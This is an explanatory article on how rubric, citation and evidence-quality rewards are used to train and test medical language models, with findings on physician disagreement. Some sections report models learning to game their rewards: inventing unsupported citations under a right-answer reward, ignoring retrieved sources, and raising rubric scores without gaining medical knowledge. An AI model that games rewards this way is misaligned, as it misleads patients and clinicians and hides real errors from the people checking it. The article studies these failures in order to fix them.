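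A doctor can score 43.7 without being wrong more than half the time, because a rubric can list everything that an ideal answer would contain, and a doctor may reasonably leave much of it out. OpenAI's choice of examples should, if anything, have favoured the doctors, because many were conversations that models were likely to get wrong. That makes the models' lead more impressive. But The Decoder points out that OpenAI built the test and ran its own models on it, and says it is unclear why GPT-5.4 scored 11 points higher inside ChatGPT for Clinicians. The product can search peer-reviewed sources, which may have helped, but the design of the test may also have contributed.

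The original HealthBench is becoming less useful for comparing the best models. OpenAI believes the benchmark is approaching a "noise ceiling" for these models and recommends the professional version instead. GPT-6 Astra scored only 1.3 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on the original, compared with 4.2 points higher on the professional version. Astra scored 56.9 on the original before any adjustment for length, below the 67.2 that OpenAI had reported for GPT-5 a year earlier. Length is probably part of the reason, since a longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion and Astra's answers are fairly short.

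### From a rubric to a reward

Reinforcement learning requires only a numerical score for each answer, which a rubric can provide. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) developed a method for training models with rubric scores that later medical projects have built on. They worked at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, and had about 20,000 medical questions, far too many for physicians to write a rubric for each.

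They therefore gave a language model, GPT-4o, each question with a reference answer and told it to write between 7 and 20 criteria. Someone with no medical training had to be able to check each criterion on its own. GPT-4o wrote an average of 7.5 criteria per question, close to the minimum. It labelled each one as essential, important, optional or a pitfall, meaning a common mistake.

One of the questions concerns a 65 kg man with severe metabolic acidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, and asks how much sodium bicarbonate he should get in the first four hours. The reference answer uses a standard formula to work out a total of 780 milliequivalents (mEq). It then recommends only about 150 mEq at first, because correcting the acidosis too fast can cause complications. GPT-4o turned this answer into seven criteria:

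- two essential ones, for applying the formula and recommending about 150 mEq
- three important ones, for explaining why the first dose is partial, showing the calculation and using the patient's data
- an optional one, for interpreting one of his blood results
- a pitfall, for failing to mention the danger of correcting too fast

In training, the policy, a small open model called Qwen2.5-7B, wrote 16 answers to the question. The judge was GPT-4o-mini, and Gunjal and colleagues tried two ways of turning its assessments into a reward.

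In explicit aggregation, the judge checks each criterion separately, and the reward is the total weight of the criteria the answer meets divided by the total available, much as in HealthBench. An essential criterion counts for 1.0, an important one for 0.7 and an optional one for 0.3. Avoiding a pitfall earns 0.9, so there are no negative weights. Suppose an answer to the bicarbonate question applies the formula, uses the patient's data and interprets the blood result correctly, but then recommends giving all 780 mEq at once, which the reference answer warns against. It still earns 2.0 of the 5.3 points available, for a reward of 0.38.

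In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole rubric along with the answer and gives a single rating from 1 to 10, which is rescaled to a reward between 0 and 1. A sensible judge could give the answer a low rating because of the overdose, however good the arithmetic is. But nobody can see how the judge arrived at its rating, whereas a developer can trace a reward from explicit aggregation to particular criteria.

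GRPO then compares the 16 rewards, as it did with the four answers about statins. All 16 answers share one rubric, so dividing every score by 5.3 doesn't change the advantages, because it shrinks both the gaps between the rewards and the standard deviation by the same factor. Even if all 16 recommended 780 mEq, the ones with the neatest calculations would still get positive advantages.

### What the rubrics added

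In the main experiment, training with implicit aggregation scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, in relative terms, than training on a judge's rating alone. It also scored up to 7% higher on a multiple-choice science test, which suggests that the benefit extends beyond tests with rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues also applied one short list of generic criteria, such as accuracy and concision, to every question, but this did worse than using criteria written for each question.

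A smaller experiment by Gunjal and colleagues is more informative about physicians' contribution because it used HealthBench conversations for which physicians had already written rubrics. They trained on 3,500 of these conversations and tested on 1,000 others. Every method with criteria used implicit aggregation.

| Source of the training signal | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers | 20.4 |
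| Judge's rating of the answer alone | 23.9 |
| Judge's rating against a reference answer | 31.7 |
| Criteria that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0 |
| Physicians' own criteria | 34.8 |
| Criteria that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9 |

Most of the improvement over bare ratings came from giving the judge a good answer to compare with, and turning that answer into criteria added about four points. In the table, Gunjal and colleagues' weakest rubric method beat ratings against a reference by only 0.3 points, though they call the improvement significant. Another run that seems to have used the same recipe as the bottom row scored 37.2%, so differences of a point or two probably mean little. By that standard, the physicians' and the model's criteria did equally well.

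Developers can save physicians' time by having them write or approve one good answer and leaving the list of criteria to a model. Removing physicians entirely hurts results more, since criteria written without a reference answer did worse. But a model that derives criteria from a reference answer also copies that answer's mistakes. If 150 mEq were the wrong first dose, training would penalize every answer that gave the right one.

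Two other variations had little effect. Training without the importance labels gave 38.8%, slightly more than with them, and removing the pitfalls made no difference. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that the pitfalls didn't help because a model is bad at predicting another model's mistakes, which may take a clinician's experience. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%. Rubrics also helped weak judges, though unevenly. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, the trained model scored 26.7% with rubrics and 22.0% without them, while with a 14-billion-parameter judge the scores were 25.0% and 24.9%.

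### Reusing what physicians have written

Many of HealthBench's criteria overlap. One might penalize an answer for inventing a laboratory result and another for changing a patient's symptoms, but both require the answer to match the patient's record. *Health-SCORE* (Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues, 2026) used this overlap to reduce the physicians' criteria for health data tasks to 29 general ones.

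The researchers used software to group criteria with similar meanings, then revised the groups by hand with help from domain experts. Two experts checked 500 of the assignments and agreed on 95% of them. For each new question, a language model rates the relevance of each of the 29 criteria on a five-point scale, and only the most relevant ones count. For each of those, an answer scores +1 for meeting a positive criterion, −1 for doing something a negative criterion describes, and 0 otherwise. The reward is the average of these scores.

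Qwen3-8B scored 0.35 on new health data conversations after training with the selection step, but only 0.05 after training with all 29 criteria applied every time. A criterion about the layout of a clinical note is useful when a doctor wants a note, but it distorts the reward for an answer about a rash.

Yang and colleagues tested the trained models against physicians' original rubrics, so that they weren't judging the 29 criteria by those same criteria. Training with Health-SCORE worked better than training with generic criteria or with criteria that GPT-4.1 wrote for each question, and nearly as well as training on the physicians' own rubrics. It also gave the best results on CSEDB, a Chinese-language test of safety and effectiveness that other researchers built, so the criteria seem to carry over to different questions. Developers can also put the selected criteria in a finished model's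 instructions, without further training.

General criteria cost less because they leave out medical detail. A physician's rubric for the statin question could state the thresholds from the March 2026 guideline. A reusable criterion can require only that the answer be accurate, so the judge has to supply the current thresholds.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *InfiMed-ORBIT*, instead used physicians' rubrics as examples for writing new ones. For each new medical consultation, their system finds similar HealthBench conversations and criteria, and a language model uses these as a guide to write criteria with positive and negative weights. The researchers excluded HealthBench Hard conversations from this process because they planned to use them for testing.

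The researchers also removed material the policy would learn little from. They had the policy answer each question several times and dropped the question if the answers nearly always scored very well or very badly. They also dropped any criterion the policy already met consistently. During training, they skipped groups of answers with almost equal rewards, since the advantages in such a group are mostly noise.

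The policy was Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters that scored 7.0 on HealthBench Hard before training. Training on about 2,000 consultations raised its score to 27.5. With 8,000 it reached 33.6, and with 28,000 it reached 37.3. The much larger GPT-4.1 scored 13.2.

### Criteria on which three models agree

Both of those methods start from rubrics that physicians wrote. *ConRub-Med* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) instead used language models to write all the criteria and tried to limit errors by requiring agreement. GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each independently proposed 20 to 30 criteria for a question. A fourth model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, removed faulty criteria and grouped those with the same meaning. The method kept a criterion only if all three models had proposed some version of it. Each question had at most ten of these criteria, plus two general ones about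 factual correctness and appropriateness.

The finished collection has 5,166 questions, seven in ten of them from the set that Gunjal and colleagues released. For 17 questions, two medical experts compared criteria the models agreed on with criteria from a single model, without knowing which were which. Both experts rated 99.3% of the agreed criteria clinically relevant, against about 86% of the single-model criteria. They found nearly all the criteria in both groups medically valid, so requiring agreement mainly removed criteria that were valid but clinically irrelevant.

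Zhu and colleagues also changed the scoring. If a criterion calls for the current statin threshold, a yes-or-no judge gives zero both to an answer that omits the threshold and to one that gets it wrong. In ConRub-Med, the judge marks each criterion "correct" (+1), "missing" (0) or "wrong" (−1), and the reward is the average of these scores, with a penalty for excessive length. Scoring errors below omissions discourages the policy from guessing, though correct content can still offset an error. An answer that is correct on two criteria and wrong on a third averages one third, the same as an answer that is correct on one and doesn't address the other two.

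The last addition deals with ties, in which the whole group of eight answers to a question gets the same reward and GRPO gets no training signal. Ties rose from 2.8% of groups in the first pass through the data to 7.7% in the third, mostly because every answer had a perfect score. In these cases, a judge compares the answers in pairs, then repeats each comparison with the order swapped. A preference counts only if the judge picks the same answer both times.

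The policy came from the same model family as InfiMed-ORBIT's. Zhu and colleagues report these scores on HealthBench Hard:

| Training method | Questions or consultations | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 6.3 |
| Criteria from one model, yes-or-no scoring | 5,166 | 23.6–26.0 |
| Agreed criteria, yes-or-no scoring | 5,166 | 32.7 |
| Agreed criteria, three-way scoring | 5,166 | 36.4 |
| ConRub-Med with all its parts | 5,166 | 38.98 |
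| InfiMed-ORBIT | 8,000 | 33.60 |
| InfiMed-ORBIT | 28,000 | 37.30 |

Agreement between models seems to help a lot, since it added almost seven points to the best result from a single model. ConRub-Med scored only slightly higher than InfiMed-ORBIT's largest run, but it used less than a fifth as many questions.

The evidence for the tie-breaking step is weaker. The judge found consistent preferences in only 90 of the roughly 15,500 groups in the training run, yet adding the step coincided with a rise from 44 to 75 on a general test of following instructions. Such a large effect from so few groups would be surprising. The researchers trained each version only once, so ordinary variation between runs could explain much of the change.

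Agreement can't catch an error that all three models share, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge. If all three still used the old statin thresholds, a policy would lose points for giving the new ones. Requiring unanimity can also discard a useful criterion that only one model generated.

### What small models learned from rubrics

It is odd for a model with 4 billion parameters to beat GPT-4.1 on difficult medical conversations. Zhu and colleagues' other results help explain it, because they gave the same models MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice medical exam questions:

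| Model | HealthBench Hard | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 6.3 | 57.5 |
| ConRub-Med | 39.0 | 59.1 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 37.7 | 80.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.0 | 84.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.6 | 79.8 |

Training raised the small model's HealthBench Hard score by more than 32 points but its exam score by less than two. Its score on PubMedQA, which tests conclusions from research abstracts, fell from 76.4 to 71.8. On HealthBench Hard, it overtook all three models that had written its criteria, but it remained far behind them on the exam. Training with the rubrics apparently improved its ability to write answers that score well on HealthBench but added little to its medical knowledge.

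InfiMed-ORBIT's scores by axis fit this explanation. In Wang and colleagues' largest run, completeness rose from 0.8 to 48.9 and context awareness from 0 to 31.3. Accuracy rose less, from 24.1 to 38.1, and communication quality fell from 57.5 to 42.1. By theme, the model improved at referring emergencies (from 9.3 to 51.6) and at asking for missing context (from 8.5 to 50.5), but it scored only 10.8 on health data tasks.

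Some of those habits are worth having. A model that can explain what chest pain might indicate but doesn't tell the person to call an ambulance is dangerous, and if rubric training fixes that, the fix may matter more than a slightly higher exam score. But because rubrics reward these habits, a high rubric score is poor evidence of medical knowledge, particularly for a small model trained on similar rubrics.

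### OpenAI's physician network

OpenAI has continued to collect physicians' judgements since releasing HealthBench. In June 2026 it described a network of more than 260 physicians in 60 countries, who work in 49 languages and 26 specialties. They look at example responses, describe what an ideal one would do and identify how models fail. They have reviewed more than 700,000 responses, or about 2,700 each if 260 physicians did all the work.

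The panel that preferred GPT-5.5 Instant's responses to physicians' own rated them higher on accuracy, communication, completeness, instruction following and usefulness for health decisions. It also found that the model was less likely than the physicians to miss warning signs or a needed referral, overlook local conditions or fail to ask for missing context. The physicians could not use AI to write their responses, so the comparison doesn't show how well a doctor working with a chatbot would have done.

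In a separate check before the launch of ChatGPT for Clinicians, doctors tried it on 6,924 conversations from their everyday work and rated 99.6% of the responses safe and accurate, The Decoder reports. If they rated one response per conversation, about 28 responses did not get that rating. OpenAI also runs automated monitors on real conversations. It says the share of health responses with at least one flagged factual problem fell by 71% in two months, but it gives no starting rate, so the number of remaining problems is unknown.

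OpenAI says that physicians' feedback "becomes rubrics and evaluation criteria" that researchers use to measure models. It is less specific about how the feedback changes the model, saying that it "informs how ChatGPT responds to health questions" and that working with physicians helps the company improve those responses over time. From this wording, OpenAI could be training directly on physicians' criteria or using them only to find weaknesses and choose between versions of a model. The success of Rubrics as Rewards on HealthBench is not evidence that OpenAI uses the same method.

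## Rewarding strong evidence and reliable sources

Some medical questions already have an agreed answer, so developers can compute a reward without asking a physician for a preference or a rubric. Licensing exams supply thousands of these questions. The model reasons in writing and picks an option, and a program gives it a reward of 1 if the option matches the answer key and 0 otherwise. This reward costs almost nothing to compute, and the model can't raise it by using a confident tone or tidy headings.

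A reward for answering multiple-choice questions correctly depends only on the final choice. With four options, a model that guesses is right a quarter of the time, and training then makes the reasoning before a lucky guess more likely. A model can also receive the reward by giving a memorized answer and citing an unrelated source.

### Right answers with invented support

In *MedAgent-R1*, Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) measured how a reward for right answers alone affects a model's use of sources. They turned a model with 7 billion parameters into an agent, which decides for itself what to look up. It searches guidelines, drug information and abstracts from PubMed, the main index of medical research. It then writes a short summary of the evidence with numbered citations and answers the question. They first trained it to imitate searches by a stronger model, keeping only examples with correct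 answers and well-supported claims, and then applied GRPO with the reward for right answers.

Average accuracy on four exam-style tests rose from 69.6% to 74.6%, but the share of claims that had no citation, or cited a passage that didn't support them, rose from 16.5% to 31.8%. A model twice the size showed almost the same increase.

One test question is how to treat a 62-year-old man with newly diagnosed diabetes who had a heart attack two years ago. The agent looked up one guideline and correctly chose metformin and empagliflozin. It then added from memory that empagliflozin had cut major cardiovascular events by 38% in a trial. The answer earned the full reward, even though the trial had found a 14% reduction in those events and a 38% reduction in cardiovascular deaths.

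Unsupported claims can be true, so the 31.8% is not an error rate. In the same answer, for example, the agent gave a kidney-function limit for the drug without looking it up, and the limit was roughly right. Still, the agent seems to have learned to ignore what it read. When Chen and colleagues replaced the retrieved passages with irrelevant text, its accuracy fell by only 5 points, compared with 17 points for a version trained to support its claims.

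Gu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical-R1*, saw a similar effect in a 3-billion-parameter model that looks nothing up. Training on exam answers raised its accuracy on US licensing questions from 42.0% to 50.4%, but the number of fabricated or unsupported claims per answer rose from 0.69 to 1.21. They therefore designed a reward for accuracy, faithfulness and comprehensiveness that a program can compute without human labels:

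$$r = 10\,r_{\text{accuracy}} + r_{\text{reasoning}} + 0.5\,r_{\text{consistency}}$$

The accuracy term is 1 for the right option and 0 otherwise. The reasoning term is 1 if the model separates its analysis from its conclusion in the required format, plus 0.5 if the conclusion refers back to the analysis. The consistency term is the share of the text that is relevant, so stray words in another language, for example, lower it. A right answer earns between 10 and 12 points, and a wrong one at most 2.

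The smaller reward terms matter most when the policy's answers to a question are all right or all wrong. The accuracy term then gives no signal, and because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, a half-point difference in the format score can produce as large an advantage as a difference in accuracy would.

With this reward, the model made 1.06 unsupported claims per answer, fewer than with the plain exam reward but more than before training. The best version, which was first trained to imitate a stronger model, made 0.76 and was 53.1% accurate. It also made about twice as many correct, relevant claims as the original model, so the number of unsupported claims per correct claim fell by nearly half. Most of that improvement probably came from the imitation, because a model trained first on imitation and then with the plain exam reward made only 0.81 unsupported claims per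 answer.

The formula does not compare claims with sources, so an answer containing the invented 38% could earn all 12 points if its conclusion referred back to an analysis with the same mistake.

### Checking a citation

A reward for citations can depend on whether the source exists, whether it supports the sentence, and whether it is strong evidence. A program can check the first by looking up the paper in a database. For the second, a person or a judge model has to read the paper. The third also requires knowing how the researchers did the study and what other studies found. An answer about statins could cite a real report of one patient and describe it accurately, but the report would still be weak evidence about how statins affect other people.

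Training models to cite sources began with human raters and general questions. For WebGPT (2021), OpenAI had a model search the web and collect quotations, and people chose the answer they preferred from each pair it wrote. For GopherCite (2022), DeepMind also asked raters whether each answer was plausible and whether the quoted passage supported it. DeepMind's researchers noticed that a supported answer can be false. When someone asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, the model answered "wings" and quoted a passage about the company's slogan.

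Language models that can search the web still often make medical statements that their cited sources don't support. Kevin Wu and colleagues at Stanford reported in *Nature Communications* in 2025 that this was true of about 30% of the individual medical statements from GPT-4o with web search.

Chen and colleagues tried to train this fault away by withholding credit for a right answer unless the citations held up:

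$$R = r_{\text{acc}}\cdot \mathbf{1}[r_{\text{faith}}>0] + 0.5\,r_{\text{faith}} + 0.2\,r_{\text{valid}} + 0.1\,r_{\text{concise}}$$

A small language model estimates the probability that each cited passage implies the claim attached to it. If every claim scores above 0.7, $r_{\text{faith}}$ is the average score. If any claim misses this threshold or has no citation, $r_{\text{faith}}$ is −0.5 and the bracketed condition fails, so a correct answer gets no accuracy credit. The term $r_{\text{valid}}$ is the share of searches that return relevant text, and $r_{\text{concise}}$ is a penalty for repeated searching, which stops the policy from collecting passages until one happens to fit.

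Leaving aside those last two terms, a right answer whose claims average 0.9 earns 1.45. A wrong answer with equally good support earns 0.45, and a right answer with a single unsupported claim earns −0.25. Training therefore rewards a well-cited wrong answer more than a right one with one unsupported claim. This seems harsh, but it didn't lower accuracy. The trained agent scored 75.1% on the exams, and 4.7% of its claims lacked support. When the condition was removed and nothing else changed, 12.8% lacked support.

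Some of this fall was to be expected because the reward and the test check almost the same thing. Physicians' ratings are more convincing. Three physicians, who didn't know which model had written each answer, rated this agent's use of evidence 4.32 out of 5 and that of the agent trained on exam answers 2.87. This agent also scored 13 points higher for safety on HealthBench conversations, whereas training on exam answers alone had barely changed that score.

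*EvidenceAgentBench* (Gumus, 2026) tested the checks separately on 65 questions from systematic reviews in the respected Cochrane series, published between July and October 2026. A program compares every citation with a log of the agent's searches and deducts 6 points for a source the agent invented or never retrieved. A judge deducts 4 points for citing an irrelevant source. Another criterion requires wording that matches the GRADE certainty of the evidence: a plain statement for high certainty, "probably" for moderate, "may" for low and "very uncertain" for very low.

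The four agents tested did well when they could find the review itself, scoring between 0.84 and 0.90 out of 1. They lost points most often for their wording, in 19% to 33% of runs, and 78% of those answers were worded too strongly. A second judge agreed with the first on 94% of decisions. Most of their disagreements were about whether a source was irrelevant, and the disagreements were enough to change the agents' ranking. A developer can therefore trust a program's check for invented sources more than a judge's check for irrelevant ones. Gumus drafted the criteria alone, and physicians are still reviewing them.

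Requiring a citation for every claim can also be a mistake. *MedProbeBench* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) asked 17 AI systems to write guidelines on tumours and compared the results with World Health Organization (WHO) reference books. The best system scored 0.631 out of 1. Only 43% of the claims in the WHO's own text have a citation, so this rule would reject much of what these experts wrote. The number of references a system lists determines 40% of the benchmark's score for finding sources. This is tolerable in a test, but a model trained on this score could raise it by adding unnecessary references.

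### Med-R3 and the strength of a source

None of these rewards gives a systematic review more credit than a case report. Lu and colleagues designed Med-R3 to do so. They collected about 10,500 questions, mostly from medical exams, and rewrote the multiple-choice ones as open questions. A large model, DeepSeek-R1, used searches to write solutions, and the researchers kept about five good ones per question. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, broke each solution into small linked facts, such as "asbestos causes mesothelioma", and noted whether each fact came from a document or from the model's own knowledge.

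The policy could search 600,000 research papers, 470,000 Wikipedia entries, 10,000 books and 10,000 guidelines. It trained with GRPO in three stages, each with its own reward:

| Stage | Terms in the reward |
|---|---|
| 1. Reasoning | correct format; correct answer; similarity to the reference solutions; at least three searches |
| 2. Searching | correct format; correct answer; evidence level of the documents; share of the reasoning that came from documents |
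| 3. Combining the two | correct format; correct answer |

The format term is 1 or 0. The judge, again DeepSeek-V3, scores the answer 2 if fully correct, 1 if partly correct and 0 if wrong. The researchers rescale the terms before adding them.

Similarity to the reference solutions has three parts, and each uses whichever reference is closest. The first measures how close the two texts are in meaning. The second measures how far the medical entities and the relations between them overlap, dividing the number in common by the number of distinct ones in either text. If a solution mentions six entities and the policy mentions four of them plus two others, the overlap for entities is 4/8, or 0.5. The third compares chains of linked facts:

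$$R_{\text{logical}}=\max_i\;\frac{2}{K(K+1)}\sum_{j=1}^{K} j\,J_{ij}$$

Here $J_{ij}$ is the overlap between the policy's chains of $j$ facts and those in reference solution $i$, and $K$ is the greatest chain length that both contain. Multiplying by $j$ gives longer chains more weight. All of this rewards the policy for reasoning like DeepSeek-R1, even where DeepSeek-R1 reasons badly.

The search requirement is crude but effective. After the first stage, the 7-billion-parameter version searched 3.67 times per question with the requirement and 0.44 times without it.

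In the second stage, the judge assigns each of the $D$ retrieved documents a level $e_j$ from 1 (systematic reviews) to 6 (background information or expert opinion). The reward for evidence quality is

$$R_{\text{quality}}=\frac{1}{D}\sum_{j=1}^{D}(7-e_j)$$

Suppose the policy searches for evidence on statins and retrieves a systematic review, two randomized trials, a cohort study and an opinion piece. These score 6, 5, 5, 4 and 1, an average of 4.2. Without the opinion piece, the average would be 5. The other new reward term is the proportion of facts in the reasoning that came from retrieved documents, so the policy receives less reward if it finds a good review but doesn't use it.

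GRADE uses study type only as a starting point, but Med-R3's quality term depends only on study type. A sloppy trial gets the same score as a careful one, and a systematic review of statins after a heart attack gets the full 6 points even if the 55-year-old has never had a heart attack.

Guidelines are a bigger problem because the researchers put 10,000 of them in the library, but the instructions to the judge list no level for them. A judge that treats the March 2026 statin guideline as expert opinion gives it 1 point, and one that treats it as a systematic review gives it 6. *From Evidence-Based Medicine to Knowledge Graph* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a search system for sports rehabilitation that avoids this ambiguity by putting guidelines and expert consensus at the top, above systematic reviews. The two projects could therefore rank the same statin guideline at opposite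 ends, although both appeal to evidence-based medicine. The sports rehabilitation system learns from data how much a higher grade should count, and the grade mainly decides between documents of similar relevance.

In Med-R3's own evaluation, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 56.0 across nine tests, compared with 50.0 for the better of two general methods for training models to search. Removing the evidence-quality term lowered the average to 54.2, and removing the term for overlap of entities and relations lowered it to 52.6. The tests measure whether the answers were right, not whether better sources supported them. The evidence term may have helped simply by steering searches away from weak documents.

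Two clinical researchers also assigned levels to 150 documents, and the judge agreed with them well, scoring 0.74 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. But when physicians examined 300 questions that a trained model had got wrong, they attributed 14% of the failures to ignoring stronger evidence. In one case, the model relied on a 2020 observational study instead of a large randomized trial from 2023. In another 33% of the failures, the model had found suitable documents but misread them, for instance by mistaking correlation for causation.

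The last stage may also undo some of the second stage's training, because it rewards only format and the answer. Chen and colleagues' agent began inventing support under a similar reward. Searches per question barely fell in the last stage, from 4.81 to 4.56, but this count doesn't measure whether the search results were used.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) rewarded the use of evidence more directly in *FaithMed*. They worked with clinicians to write 15 criteria for five steps of evidence-based medicine: asking a clear question, finding evidence, appraising it, applying it to the patient and reviewing the decision. A judge scores each step of the model's work on the relevant criteria, and GRPO compares that step with those the model took in other attempts after reading similar documents. A good search can therefore earn credit even if the model later misreads the result.

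The 4-billion-parameter model averaged 61.2% on seven exam-style tests, compared with 56.5% when trained on answers alone. Spreading the same scores over the whole attempt nearly eliminated the gain, with an average of 56.8%. The model's score for appraising evidence rose from 26.1 to 48.5 out of 100, but its score for reviewing its decision reached only 19.1. A model could also learn to stage some of the behavior that the criteria reward, such as naming a tempting wrong diagnosis and then correcting itself.

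### Rewards tied to guidelines

Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks*, raised the same concern about HealthBench. They praised its openness but objected that its criteria rest on expert opinion instead of stronger evidence. Such criteria may reflect the habits of one region or one doctor. They see the greatest risk in poorer countries, because local guidelines there may differ and the benchmark has little on neglected tropical diseases. *GAPS* (2025), which describes a benchmark with criteria generated from guidelines, similarly argues that without a formal link to the evidence hierarchy, a "correct" answer on HealthBench may not match what guidelines recommend.

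The objection is strong for criteria about which treatment works, but weaker for a criterion such as asking about blood pressure before advising on statins. No one needs a randomized trial to justify asking that question, and physicians are good at noticing when a response omits it.

Mutisya and colleagues propose tying rewards to dated versions of guidelines that draw on systematic reviews and GRADE ratings. Each criterion would point to a recommendation, and better-supported recommendations would carry more weight. Developers could override a recommendation where the context required it, and they would add information about patient outcomes as it became available.

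When the heart societies replaced their 2018 guideline, the dates alone would have let a program find every criterion that used the old statin thresholds and send it to someone for revision. With ordinary rubrics, a developer has to rely on a physician to remember which criteria need updating.

Weighting by certainty is riskier because evidence about rare side effects is often of low certainty. Trials are usually too small to detect them. A reward based only on the GRADE rating would teach a model to value a warning about a rare but serious reaction less than a statement about a well-proven minor benefit. The weight should depend on both certainty and the harm an omission could do, and GRADE doesn't set that weight.

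Guidelines can also conflict. For example, a 55-year-old smoker with a ten-year cardiovascular risk of 6% is below the lowest threshold at which the USPSTF suggests offering a statin, but within the heart societies' intermediate band. Both guidelines are current, so checking for the latest version doesn't resolve the conflict. A criterion could require the answer to describe both positions and explain that they give different weight to a small benefit. That seems better than rewarding whichever guideline the developer loaded, though answers would be long on subjects with five or six competing guidelines.

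A guideline can be behind the evidence on the day it appears, and the heart societies' new guideline was already more than a year behind. For 29 questions in Gumus's benchmark, an earlier version of the Cochrane review had reached a comparable conclusion, and the new version changed that conclusion for 11 of them. Reviewers are probably more likely to update a review when important new trials appear, so this isn't a typical rate. Still, for those 11 questions, a reward tied to the earlier version would have penalized a model for reporting the newer conclusion. Updating the reward after every new trial would make it too sensitive to single trials, which can mislead.

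The available evidence doesn't cover every kind of patient. Zhang, Song and colleagues give the example of a parent asking about exercise for a child who has just had surgery for congenital heart disease. As of 2024, the evidence for such children was limited and mostly observational. A reward based on study type would rank a large trial in adults above a modest study of children, though the study of children might be more useful. A panel using GRADE can lower its rating for this reason, but it rates evidence for a group, not for each person who asks. Somebody still has to decide when a patient is different enough to need an exception, and a judge has to recognize the case. FaithMed includes a criterion for whether the model compared the people in a study with the patient in the question. Even after training, the 4-billion-parameter model scored only 41.4 out of 100 for applying evidence.

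### Knowing a guideline and using it

*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents Med Evidence Bench, a test much like the reward that Mutisya and colleagues want. Physicians wrote the criteria, and every criterion that makes a medical claim cites a passage in a dated source. Any safety-critical error reduces the score for that item to zero, whereas on HealthBench good features can make up for a dangerous one.

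The researchers tested ten models at three levels:

| Level | Items | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Guideline knowledge, in multiple-choice questions | 319 | 0.975–0.997 |
| Standardized scenarios, which state the question and give the facts needed | 852 | 0.292–0.658 |
| Real-world scenarios, which give a laboratory report without stating the problem | 365 | 0.182–0.447 |

The worst model missed eight questions on guideline knowledge, and the best missed one. Rewarding models like these for recalling recommendations would teach them almost nothing, because nearly all their answers would earn the same reward.

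In the real-world scenarios, the models averaged 0.770 for picking out the important information in the report, but 0.165 for matching it to evidence and 0.160 for the final recommendation. They scored higher, at 0.366, for applying evidence than for matching it. The matching criteria require a model to state the rule and name a source, and a model may have used the right rule without saying where it came from. Some of the low matching score may therefore reflect missing citations rather than medical errors.

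The drop between levels has other causes too. A multiple-choice question needs one correct letter, while an open answer can lose points for everything it leaves out. Two models scored higher when the researchers asked them for more detail. Zhao and colleagues warn that no one can attribute the gap to difficulty alone, because the formats differ. They also used only Chinese-language material and make no claim about benefit to patients.

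Even so, the gap is too large to dismiss, so a guideline-based reward should measure whether the policy can tell from the patient's details which recommendation is relevant. This is also the hardest part to score. The automated judge agreed well with physicians overall, but the physicians agreed least with each other about whether an answer had applied the evidence correctly. Training on those criteria would put the most weight on the labels that physicians disagreed about most.

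### When an official source changes its position

To reward a model for using reliable sources, someone has to decide which sources are reliable. Developers often do this in a line of instructions to a judge, as Lu and colleagues did with their six levels. Official health agencies are the natural choice. In *FaithMed*, one of the criteria for applying evidence gives the example that guidance from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) should outweigh a general background article on questions about vaccination schedules.

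That rule was easy to defend until the CDC's advice was disputed. For years, the agency stated on its vaccines and autism page that studies had found no link. On 19 November 2025, it rewrote the page to say that "vaccines do not cause autism" is "not an evidence-based claim" because studies had not ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause autism. The agency kept the old statement as a heading, with an asterisk and a note attributing this to an agreement with a senator. In December, a WHO expert committee reviewed the research again and reaffirmed that there was no causal link.

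The new wording relies on a standard that no research could meet. Studies can show that any effect is smaller than a certain size, but they can't rule out every possible effect. By the same standard, nobody could claim that statins don't cause autism either.

Suppose a chatbot repeats the CDC's new position and cites the page. The page exists and supports the sentence. If the reward for strong evidence is based on the publisher's name, the answer would get full marks. Catching the problem requires comparing the position with the underlying studies.

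When a health organization changes its position, checking the evidence it offers is more useful than freezing the list of sources at a date when developers trusted it. A frozen list would miss justified changes, such as the heart societies' lower statin thresholds. The heart societies relied mainly on a large meta-analysis, which anyone can examine, whereas the CDC pointed to possibilities that existing studies had not ruled out. A reward system with dated sources could hold back each change of position until people had reviewed the reasons for it, though this would cause some delay.

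Those reviewers would also need a rule for honest disagreement. In August 2025, the American Academy of Pediatrics recommended COVID-19 vaccination for all children aged 6 to 23 months, while the CDC left the decision to parents and doctors. They disagreed partly about how to weigh a small risk, so a good answer should probably report both positions. On vaccines and autism, presenting two equal sides would mislead people about the evidence. A company that decides which kind of dispute it is facing has a good deal of influence over what hundreds of millions of people hear about vaccines. But a company that lets its reward follow the CDC's page automatically has made that choice too, and it would have trained its model towards opposite answers on 18 and 20 November 2025, even though the studies were the same.

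## When physicians disagree about an answer

Physicians can disagree about an answer even when they apply the same written criterion to it. To check HealthBench's AI judge, OpenAI had physicians decide whether replies met 34 widely shared criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these verdicts by 186 physicians. The verdicts cover 29,511 pairings of a reply with a criterion, and physicians disagreed on 22.5% of those pairings.

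### Where the disagreement comes from

Borgohain and Mariathas split the variance in the verdicts, or how much the verdicts differ from one another, by source. The physician's identity explains 2.4% of it, so few physicians were much stricter or more lenient than the rest. The criterion explains 15.8%, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. Neither explains the remaining 81.8%.

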